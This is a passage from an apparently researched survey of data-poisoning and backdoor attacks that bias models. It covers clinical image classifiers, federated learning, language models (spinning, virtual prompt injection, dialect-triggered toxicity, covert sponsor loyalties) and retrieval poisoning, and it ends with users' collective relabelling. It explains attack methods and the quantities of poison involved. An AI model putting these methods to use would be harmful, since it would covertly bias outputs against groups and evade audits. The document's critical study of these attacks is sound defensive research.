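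It is less clear that the backdoored model would pass an audit. At release, even without the trigger, its accuracy was 8 points higher for women than for men. Luo and Shu give no figures for a model without a backdoor, so the cause of this gap is unknown. The gap had almost disappeared after the updates. On chest X-rays, where men were the target, the gap with the trigger fell from 23 to 14 points, but a 5-point gap remained without it. With DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model, the skin-image gap with the trigger grew from 12 to 70 points, but the gap without it was still about 10.

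It is also unclear how well the backdoor survives. The percentages in the table correspond to 168 women and 172 men at release, but only 77 women and 133 men after the second update. This suggests that Luo and Shu used different test images at each stage, so the fall from 49 to 31 points may not be due to fading alone. The 31-point figure also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. More seriously, they write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage", although they assume the attacker cannot reach the customer's data. If those stages include the two updates, the experiment does not show that the backdoor survives clean training.

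The trigger was also much weaker on photographs from a different group of patients, where LLaVA's gap never exceeded 7 points. A hospital whose patients differ from those the supplier planned for may therefore be safer, though the test covered only one other dataset.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Experiments can show only that particular audits miss a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no test can detect in a realistic amount of time.

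Their first result applies to any classifier, but assumes the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature check to the model. To use the backdoor, the supplier changes an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, for instance in the last digits of the figures in a loan application. The model then gives the supplier's chosen answer. For all other inputs, it gives the same answer as the original model.

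A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof therefore assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist, an assumption most internet security also relies on. Someone who has seen a few signed applications can't sign a new one. But a tester who can read the model's parameters might notice the signature check.

The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. One of these uses random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the next layer. The supplier draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the model's decision. The training data are clean and the training algorithm runs as usual.

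The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell these numbers from truly random ones. This assumption holds if certain lattice problems are hard, and cryptographers use the same problems to design codes that should resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They did not prove it for deep networks trained in the normal way.

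Neither theorem is about fairness, but both apply to fairness audits. An audit is an efficient test, so its results for the backdoored model and a clean one will differ only negligibly. The supplier could then choose to alter only applications from people in one group. The theorems do not rule out removing or disabling a backdoor that nobody can detect.

### Biased updates in federated learning

A participant in federated learning has less power than a supplier. The server combines the participants' updates, usually by averaging them, so the other updates dilute a biased one. The attacker also can't see the other participants' data, so it is hard to compute which poisoned records would bias the shared model.

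*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) avoids this problem by tampering with the update instead of the data. The malicious participant first trains the model as usual. It then finds the parameters that matter least for predictions about the favoured group, and adjusts mainly those to make the model worse for the target group. A penalty keeps the update close to what normal training would have produced. Accuracy for the favoured group should therefore change little, and the server should be less likely to reject the update.

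| Data | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs, by sex) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 91% | 88% |
| Adult (incomes, by race) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 80% |
| UTKFace (photographs, by race) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 87% | 84% |

*Equal-opportunity gap and accuracy when the server averages the updates, from Meerza and Liu.*

When Meerza and Liu had participants poison their own data with the methods of Solans and colleagues and of Mehrabi and colleagues, the CelebA gap rose only to 0.25 and 0.24, and accuracy fell further. Four methods for training fair federated models did not stop the new attack, but they reduced the CelebA gap to between 0.31 and 0.36. The attack needed a substantial share of the participants. On Adult and UTKFace, each participant had a 20% chance of being malicious. For CelebA, the results table gives 10%, but the text gives 30% for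 the same result.

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, used a simpler method. Their malicious participant trains on its own data but subtracts a measure of unfairness $M$ from the usual penalty $\ell$:

$$\min_w \; \ell(w) - \lambda M(w).$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the update more biased but usually less accurate. With ten participants and data from Adult, one attacker raised the statistical parity gap from 0.37 to 0.44, and two raised it to 0.50. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 72%. But three quarters of the people in Adult have the lower income, so a model that predicted the lower income for everyone would be 75% accurate. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can bias a weak model without reducing its accuracy, which is not very good evidence that the attack is stealthy.

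When Kasyap and colleagues divided the Adult data by personal characteristics instead of at random, as might happen when banks serve different communities, the attack was stronger but no longer stealthy. One attacker raised the gap from 0.31 to 0.59 and cut accuracy from 72% to 60%. Two attackers raised the gap to 0.99 and cut accuracy to 50%.

The paper's headline claim of a 90% increase in bias is misleading. It refers to a rise in the gap from 0.001 to 0.010 on another dataset, where the server used a fairness method called FairTrade. The percentage is the increase divided by the final value. The model remained almost perfectly fair by this measure.

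Kasyap and colleagues also reran Meerza and Liu's attack on the Adult dataset, with one malicious participant in ten. The attack had almost no effect when the server averaged the updates. The statistical parity gap stayed at 0.371, and the equalized-odds gap went from 0.298 to 0.297. This suggests that, with few attackers, the attack is less reliable than Meerza and Liu's table implies. It does not refute their result, because they used about twice the share of attackers and a different network.

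*Fairis* defines a stealthy attack as one in which the biased update's accuracy is close to normal. A server that checks only accuracy will miss such an update.

### Using a finished model to sort people by group

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, studied what an attacker can do who cannot change the training data, the updates or the model, and can only submit images to a finished model and read its answers. They attacked a publicly available filter from Falcons.ai that labels images as "normal" or "not safe for work", and made it sort photographs of faces by race, age or sex.

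The attacker lays the same mask over every photograph before submitting it to the filter. The mask changes the brightness or colour of some regions and distorts or compresses others. A search program starts with random masks, keeps those that work best at making the filter label one group "normal" and the other "not safe for work", and alters them at random to produce the next generation. Finding one mask took about five hours and up to 26 million queries. The attacker then uses the filter's label to guess the person's group.

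In three runs, this method distinguished Black from white faces in new photographs with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was only 64% to 66% for sex and for whether a person was over 25. Mild blurring, shifting or compression of the masked images reduced accuracy by at most about two points.

Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor that activates bias already in the model. They report that in all 12 runs on race, the masks made the filter label white faces as unsafe, and suggest that its training data may have contained more white people in unsafe images. They add that this does not prove the filter is biased. Their published scoring formula weakens the evidence further, because it seems to reward masks that produce this pairing of groups and labels. If the program used that formula, every run would have gone in the same direction whatever the filter had learned.

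The method doesn't depend on demographic bias. In another test, Cerreta and Costa used a mask to make a model trained on handwritten digits distinguish the letters A and B with 96% accuracy. The method only requires a consistent difference in how the model responds to two kinds of image. For Black and white faces, that difference could come from something as simple as brightness.

This attack resembles evasion, which also works by altering inputs, but here the attacker wants information about the people in the photographs and does not care whether the filter's answers are right. It is not data poisoning or model poisoning, because nobody has changed the training data, the updates or the parameters, and it is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because nobody planted it. The filter treats everyone else's images exactly as before. Inspecting its training data for tampering would reveal nothing,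 and retraining it on the same data would not reliably remove the weakness.

The practical threat is probably modest. Cerreta and Costa used about 7,000 labelled faces to search for each mask, and an attacker with that many could train their own classifier. Using someone else's filter would give the attacker free computing power and let a company take the blame.

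## Biasing what language models say about groups

The models in the previous sections mostly choose from a short list of answers, so an auditor can count how often each group gets the wrong one. A language model writes text instead, and an attacker can make that text less favourable to a group without adding false statements.

### Four places to reach a language model

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast quantity of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. After that, they train it on preference data, in which people or other models have marked the better of two responses. Once the chatbot is in use, many systems also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to each question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented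 generation (RAG).

| Stage | What the attacker supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, comments, encyclopedia edits | What the model associates with a name or topic |
| Instruction examples | Questions with slanted responses | How the model answers on a topic, or answers certain users |
| Preference ratings | Reversed judgements | Which kind of response the model favours |
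| Retrieval | Documents | Only the material the model answers from |

To measure the effect, some researchers have a second model rate the poisoned model's responses as positive, negative or toxic. Others compare how likely the poisoned model is to write each of two opposite sentences, or use multiple-choice questions that offer a stereotype as one of the answers. Percentages from different tests can't be compared with each other.

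### Slanted text that is not wrong

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained models to write normal summaries of most articles but slanted summaries of any article that contained a chosen word. They called this spinning. A conventional backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer when a trigger appears, but they pointed out that this is unnecessary when a task has many acceptable answers. For example, a flattering summary and a hostile summary of the same news article can both be accurate.

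They trained the summarising model together with a second model that judges sentiment. The difficulty is that the judge reads words, while the summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Picking the likeliest word at each position would break the chain of gradients that training needs. They therefore gave the judge a blend of all the words,

$$\sum_w p_w\, e_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the probability of word $w$ and $e_w$ is the list of numbers that represents $w$ inside the judge. The judge's verdict can then adjust the summariser directly. The training penalty also rewards accurate summaries with and without the trigger, and pushes summaries without the trigger slightly towards the opposite sentiment, so that the slant does not spread.

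With "Bolshevik" as the trigger, the share of positive summaries of BBC articles rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. Without the trigger, it was 40.3%. A standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, so a developer who monitored that score would see little wrong. In another version, the share of summaries that the judge rated toxic rose from 31.3% to 48.9%. On four other datasets, the increase in the share of positive summaries ranged from 2.5 to 23.5 percentage points.

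Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately avoided controversial examples, so they did not test the name of an ethnic or religious group as a trigger. Using such a name would not require changing the method, but their summariser had only 140 million parameters, and the attacker controlled its training. They also describe an attack that requires only adding data to someone else's training set. The attacker uses a spun model to write slanted summaries, then adds them to that set.

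The same reasoning applies to image generators. A request for a picture of a doctor does not specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour. If poisoned training pictures made every doctor a white man, each picture would still match its request, and only a count over many pictures would reveal the bias. The count would not show whether poisoning was the cause, because an unpoisoned collection of photographs can have the same imbalance.

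### The 250-document study

The best-known result on poisoned pretraining text comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text, as is usual. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens.

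After training on 250 such documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

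The study made models produce gibberish, and its other experiments made them switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests after a trigger. None of the experiments concerned what a model writes about people or tried to bias it against any group. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

It is doubtful that 250 documents would be enough to make a model prejudiced. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document contradicts the poison. But the name of a large ethnic or religious group may appear in millions of documents, and the poison would have to outweigh their influence.

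### Planting a preference in pretraining text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to planting an opinion. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. In one attack, the poison consisted of dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always gives the answer the attacker wants. Some dialogues favoured one product, such as HP printers over Epson printers, and others stated a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas. The attack used no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the topic.

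The researchers then trained the models on clean instructions and preferences, as a developer would. They counted the attack as successful on a comparison if the model was more likely to write the planted answer than the opposite one. The poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers for both products and facts. A backdoor meant to switch off the models' safety training did not persist through the same training.

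The attack needed much more text than the gibberish backdoor. At 0.1%, the poisoned text totaled about 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It covered 100 comparisons, with roughly a million tokens for each.

Whether an outsider could get that much text into a training set is a separate problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted automatically under web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

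$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, which a program could feasibly do. The researchers simulated the posting, so the estimate doesn't account for real websites' spam protection.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

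| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

*Rise in preference for the attacker's choice, in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, from Graf and colleagues.*

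The first three columns fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share of the training data. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. On a narrow question about two brands, a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens can therefore bias a model that has had no further training.

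The last column shows that clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and removed more from the larger models. A rise of 2.6 points could easily be chance, because each score rests on about 60 test comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models several times larger. The two studies used different instruction data, and Zhang and colleagues also planted false facts, but neither difference clearly explains why the results differ.

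Planted opinions may survive the preparation of training data better than gibberish does. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. They also warn that an attacker could more easily dominate the available text in a language with little presence on the web. Speakers of such a language would be more exposed to poisoning, whether it concerned brands or the speakers themselves.

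### Slanted instruction examples

An attacker needs far fewer examples at the instruction stage, because developers use far less data there. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to behave as if a hidden instruction accompanied every question on a chosen topic. They had another model answer questions about Joe Biden under an instruction to be subtly negative, then put the questions and slanted answers in the training data without the instruction.

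The poisoned model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and is trained on 52,000 examples. With 26 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 26%, and with 52 it rose to 40%. The effect stopped growing beyond about 520 poisoned examples, partly because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, can't be answered with a slant.

| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, poisoned model |
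|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% |

*Results with 520 poisoned examples, 1% of the training data, from Yan and colleagues.*

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic on which to bias the model because the pretraining data contained much argument about it, whereas OpenAI was fairly new. If that is right, it would be easier to bias a model against a small or little-discussed group than a large one, though they did not test any demographic group.

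The attack was hard to detect from responses to general instructions, whose quality GPT-4 rated at 5.0 out of 10 for the poisoned model and 5.1 for the clean model. On questions about Biden, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so a developer who checked that topic would have noticed. The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

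### Answering one group of users worse

A model can also treat people differently according to how they write. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, as the trigger. They listed ten stereotypes about Black people and had GPT-4o generate prompts in the dialect with toxic responses that matched the stereotypes. They then fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on a mix of these and ordinary instruction examples.

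They then gave the models the same prompts in the dialect and in standard American English. Responses to the dialect became more toxic, while responses to standard English changed comparatively little. Poisoning 1% of the data, about 40 examples in the smaller of their two training sets, already produced a marked rise in the smaller model, and the effect was stronger in the larger one. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, also flagged more portrayals of aggression, criminality and low intelligence in the responses to the dialect.

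This is the nearest equivalent in language models to the group-conditional backdoors of the previous section, except that nobody has to insert a trigger. People who speak the dialect set off the poisoned behavior by writing as they normally do, and a company that tests its chatbot only in standard English would miss it. One weakness is that an automatic classifier measured the toxicity. If the poisoned models had also started to reply in dialect, part of the rise could reflect how the classifier scores dialect. The judge's findings on stereotypes make it unlikely that this explains the whole rise.

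### Reversed preference ratings

At the preference stage, annotators compare two responses, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. Under the usual formula, the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ depends on the difference between their scores $r_a$ and $r_b$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

If honest annotators prefer a respectful description of a group to a demeaning one in 95% of comparisons, the reward model learns a score difference of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9. If an attacker reverses a random quarter of the ratings about that group, the respectful description wins only 72.5% of comparisons and the difference falls to 1.0, so training rewards the chatbot for being respectful only a third as strongly. Reversing half of the ratings removes the reward entirely. As with the flipped X-ray labels, the damage stays within one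 group only if the reward model can recognise that group.

Abbas and colleagues summarise two experiments in which reversed ratings changed a language model's behaviour. In RankPoison, from 2024, a malicious annotator reversed selected ratings to make a model write longer answers, either always or only after a trigger word. PoisonBench, from the same year, tested attacks that made models less helpful or made them mention a chosen brand or politician. Its main finding was that the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of poisoned ratings, so even small shares changed the model's behaviour. Neither experiment measured how far an attacker could bias a model against a group of people.

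### Models that favour a hidden sponsor

An attacker may care less about harming a group than about promoting a company, party, religion or state. Several of the experiments above do this on a small scale, such as the ones with printers and aircraft. This harms everyone else indirectly, because a model that covertly recommends one sponsor passes over its rivals.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to make language models favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin. Their stated motive was secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances a particular actor's interests. They asked each model in 50 different ways to name its favourite country, religion or leader, and counted how often it gave the planted answer. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of target and model, including on GPT-4.1, a commercial model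 from 2025, but its strength varied widely. In a later test of three open models, the success rate in Qwen3-14B was 96% for Reagan and 12% for Catholicism, while in Gemma-4-12B it was 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism. Clean versions of all three models scored zero.

These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data, and by default every fine-tuning example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. A plausible explanation is that clean examples don't counteract what a model learns about a rare trigger, whereas they do counteract a general attitude by pulling the model back to normal. If so, prejudice against a group probably behaves more like a general attitude, at least when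 no trigger is involved.

A model that names a favourite religion may still treat believers of all religions alike. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether a model that had learned to favour Catholicism gave worse advice to Muslims or ranked Catholic job applicants higher.

The newest model tested in this section's experiments is Gemma-4-12B, which is small. Graf and colleagues also ran their experiments in 2026, but on models they built for the purpose, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. None of the experiments used the leading commercial models of late 2026. Results from Alpaca or GPT-3.5-turbo are evidence about how training works in general, but a poor guide to how much poisoned data it would take to bias a current system.

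Anyone checking whether a model was secretly poisoned to favor a company also needs a clean model for comparison. When Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca to make it more positive about OpenAI, the share of positive answers rose from 82% to 97%. An outsider who saw only the poisoned model could not have known that the share was already high before the attack.

### Poisoned documents in retrieval

Retrieval poisoning leaves the language model as it was. The attacker changes the documents it draws on when it answers. A typical retrieval system turns every document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question $q$, finds the documents whose vectors are most similar, and places them in the prompt. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

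$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_d P(y \mid q, d)\, P(d \mid q),$$

where the sum runs over the retrieved documents $d$. An attacker can write documents that make a biased answer more likely once the model reads them, which raises the first factor, or make the system retrieve those documents more often, which raises the second.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, did both. They generated documents automatically and scored each one on how credible it looked, how much authority it borrowed from invented studies and institutions, and how often it led a model to give the biased answer. Over several rounds they kept what scored well. They then altered the stored vectors of these documents. If $h_d$ is a document's vector and $h_q$ is the question's, the new vector is

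$$h_d' = h_d + \lambda\, \frac{h_d \cdot h_q}{\lVert h_q \rVert^2}\, h_q,$$

which moves the document towards the question by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. They also placed the poisoned documents first in the index so that they would win ties. Whenever the model gave a biased answer, the system wrote a new document based on it and added that to the collection as well.

The main test used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different groups. The model chooses a member of the protected group, a member of the other group, or "can't be determined". A positive question might ask who is good at mathematics, and a negative one might ask who is bad at it.

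| Model | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Fairness score before | Fairness score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 80% | 1 | 0.294 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 60% | 0.802 | 0.481 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5% | 53% | 0.644 | 0.459 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 80% | 0.574 | 0.294 |

*Positive questions about men and women, from Wang and colleagues. A fairness score of 1 means equal treatment.*

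GPT-4o-mini's fairness score fell the most. Before the attack, the model chose the man, the woman and "can't be determined" equally often. Its score was perfect because its guesses for the man and the woman balanced out, even though it gave the unbiased answer only a third of the time. After the attack, it chose the man twelve times as often as the woman. On negative questions, its score fell less, from 0.78 to 0.522. The attack also worked for questions about disability, and in a second benchmark it increased stereotyped answers about older people and Asian people.

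These results are convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. Most of the published percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each test had only about 15 questions. If so, GPT-4o-mini went from 5 biased answers to 12. The fairness score is also hard to interpret, because it combines the difference and the ratio between the groups, and its published formula contains a divisor that the paper does not define. With a divisor of 1, the formula reproduces DeepSeek-R1's starting score of 0.802 but gives about 0.13 for the poisoned GPT-4o-mini instead of the reported 0.294.

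More importantly, the attacker in this experiment could rewrite stored vectors and reorder the index, which requires being an insider or breaking into the system rather than merely publishing a web page. Wang and colleagues also tried an older attack that only adds documents designed to rank highly. It raised GPT-4o-mini's biased answers to 57% and left its fairness score at 0.876. Documents with hidden commands to the model had a larger effect, with 75% biased answers and a fairness score of 0.565. These figures better indicate what an outsider might achieve.

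Retrieval can make a model less fair without any attacker. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared document collections with different amounts of biased material removed and found that retrieval easily undermined a model's fairness training. According to Wang and colleagues, this happened even with carefully curated collections. A company that finds bias in its retrieval system should therefore compare that system with the same one running on trusted documents, as well as with the language model alone.

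The same weakness could affect systems that rank people. Wang and colleagues mention an attack by Nazary and others in which poisoned text made a recommender system promote items the attacker had chosen. A hiring tool that retrieves documents about applicants, universities or former employers could be attacked in a similar way. Demoting a whole group would be harder than promoting one item, though, because the poisoned text would have to appear in the documents retrieved for most of the group's members.

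Deleting poisoned documents is not enough to undo BiasRAG, an attack that Bagwe and colleagues described in 2025. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, explains that BiasRAG poisons the query encoder, the component that turns questions into vectors, during training. The encoder then places questions that contain a trigger close to a chosen demographic group and to concepts associated with bias against it. In a second stage, according to *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024, since updated), another survey, the attacker also plants biased associations in the document collection. If only the documents were poisoned, deleting them would restore the language model's earlier answers. After BiasRAG, the encoder would still steer triggered questions towards any biased material that remained, so the system's owner would have to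 replace the encoder as well.

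## Groups that alter data in their own favour

Label flipping, planted records and triggers can improve a group's outcomes as easily as worsen them, and people already try something similar on a small scale. *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* (Karan, 2025) gives the examples of Taylor Swift fans who organise to promote new versions of songs and people who publish flattering articles about themselves so that language models will associate their names with good things.

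### Borrowers who favour themselves

Mehrabi and colleagues mention an attacker who biases credit decisions in their own favour. Such an attacker could adapt the attack by Solans and colleagues, which makes a model refuse one group and approve another, by keeping only the part that causes approvals and using it to favour applicants like the attacker.

Poisoning can most easily win approval for applicants whom the clean model only just refuses. As with borderline refusals, changing these decisions barely lowers the model's accuracy. But the small drop in accuracy understates the damage to the lender, because one default can cancel the profit from many repaid loans.

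### Adding data to correct a model

In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2019), Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella proposed "antidote data" for recommender systems, which consists of ratings from invented users, computed so that a system trained on them makes fairer or less polarised recommendations. The algorithm and the real users' ratings stay unchanged. Computing antidote data is the same two-level problem as computing poison, except that the person adding it minimises unfairness instead of maximising it.

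In *POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies* (2020), Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues argued that most fairness methods rely on a system's operator to apply them, so they don't help when the operator is unwilling. They proposed protective optimization technologies, which are tools that let the people affected change the system's behaviour from outside. One of their two case studies was credit scoring.

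### Planting a shared signal

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how many users must coordinate changes to their own data to shift a model in their favour. One person has almost no influence on a model trained on many thousands of records, but a small group can have a lot.

A model's users can plant a backdoor in it by acting as a group. The members agree on a signal, such as an invisible watermark in a video or an odd character in a résumé, and on a label they want. Each member adds the signal to their own training record and changes its label to the agreed one. The model learns that the signal goes with the label, so anyone who later adds the signal to a new input is likely to get that label.

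Let $\alpha$ be the share of the population that takes part and $\xi$ the share of ordinary records that carry the signal anyway. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change what they predict, gives the result for an ideal classifier with unlimited data. The probability that the signal works is at least

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

Suppose a lender trains a model on 100,000 past borrowers. A group of 1,000 of them have agreed to request amounts ending in 37 cents and can get their records marked "repaid". Of the other 99,000, 99 (0.1%) happen to have requested such an amount. In the worst case, all 99 defaulted, and each has an application otherwise identical to a different group member's and cancels that member's influence. That leaves 901 of the 1,000 members, so a new applicant who adds 37 cents to the requested amount succeeds at least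 90.1% of the time.

| Members among 100,000 borrowers | 0.1% of other records carry the signal | 1% of other records carry the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.1% | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 90.1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 98.1% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 99.1% | 91% |

*Guaranteed success rates, calculated from the formula.*

To be sure of a 90% success rate, a group's members must be about ten times as common as the people who carry its signal by accident. According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), groups that have to estimate their prospects from their own members' data consistently overestimate how many members they need.

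Borrowers can't usually mark their own loans as repaid, so Hardt and colleagues also studied a version in which group members change only their features, and only those who already have the desired label add the signal. The researchers tested both versions on a small language model trained to predict IT skills from freelancers' résumés, using a dataset of nearly 30,000. The signal was a rarely used dash character inserted after every 20 words. When members changed both text and labels, they reliably controlled the model's answers with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, the model included the skill among its answers but did not reliably rank it first.

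Getting people to join is a separate problem. Suppose each member gives up $c$ to join and gains a benefit $S$ if the group succeeds, while outsiders get a fraction $\gamma$ of that benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if $(1-\gamma)S > c$. A secret signal keeps $\gamma$ low because outsiders can't use it. But if the group makes a model fairer to a whole minority, every member of that minority benefits whether or not they took part, so $\gamma$ is close to 1 and joining is rarely worthwhile.

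### Minorities who relabel their own data

*Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies that last case. Its collective tries to erase a signal rather than plant one, so that the model treats a member of the minority as it would treat the same person in the majority. Ideally, each participant would replace their label with the one they would most likely have had as a member of the majority. Nobody can observe that label, so the researchers estimated which participants were most likely to have had a favourable one and changed those participants' labels from unfavourable to favourable.

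They tried three ways of ranking the candidates:

- by the probability of a favourable label, according to a model trained only on the majority's records
- by how many of the most similar people in the majority have favourable labels
- by how close the candidate's record is to those of people in the majority with favourable labels.

The tests used COMPAS, Adult, ACS-Income (a newer set of US census incomes), a survey of American high-school students, online comments that mention Christians or Muslims, and photographs of birds, grouped by background. In each run, a random subset of the minority took part. The researchers trained boosted decision trees on the altered data and tested them on unaltered records. They measured unfairness as the average of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

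A poster by Ben-Dov and colleagues gives an example with artificial data in which flipping six labels cut this measure from 0.13 to 0.03 while the error rate stayed at 0.15. On the real datasets, unfairness fell as more of the minority took part, up to about 30%. In a talk with the same title, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2026) put the best participation level at 20% to 30%. Choosing whom to relabel generally took fewer flips than relabelling at random. The collective also needed little information about the majority. With only ten of the majority's records, it could reach nearly the same trade-off between fairness and error, though it might need more flips.

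The researchers published the results on real data as charts, without exact figures. For COMPAS and ACS-Income, the charts of this trade-off cover less than 1.5 percentage points of error, which suggests a small loss of accuracy. That loss may also be overstated, because the researchers counted errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased against the minority, some of the predictions counted as new errors are corrections.

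Relabelling narrowed the gap only up to a certain number of flips, after which the gap widened again as the unfairness shifted to the majority. Two methods that a company could apply itself closed the gap completely, but only by making many more errors. At low error rates, the collective did about as well as these methods. Ben-Dov and colleagues also proved that in one idealised setting, with a linear model and a vastly larger majority, the minority's labels make no difference because the majority alone determines the decision boundary. The model then classifies the majority perfectly and the minority no better than chance. Recruiting more people may not help if the company already uses a fairness method. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Theory of collective action* summarises earlier work in which larger groups did not always have more influence over fair learning algorithms.

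Erasing a bias is harder than planting a signal. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for erasure is

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the average change in the probability of a label when the signal is removed. If $\tau$ is 0.05, a guarantee of 90% takes half the population, against 1% for the rare signal in the loan example. Few records contradict a rare signal, whereas an existing bias has the support of everyone's ordinary data. The guarantee describes the worst case and assumes that participants are a random sample of the whole population. The case for minority-only action therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

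### When several groups act at once

A platform with millions of users may attract several such campaigns. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each inserting its own character to get its own target label. A group that succeeded almost every time when acting alone could succeed only about 25% of the time when both acted.

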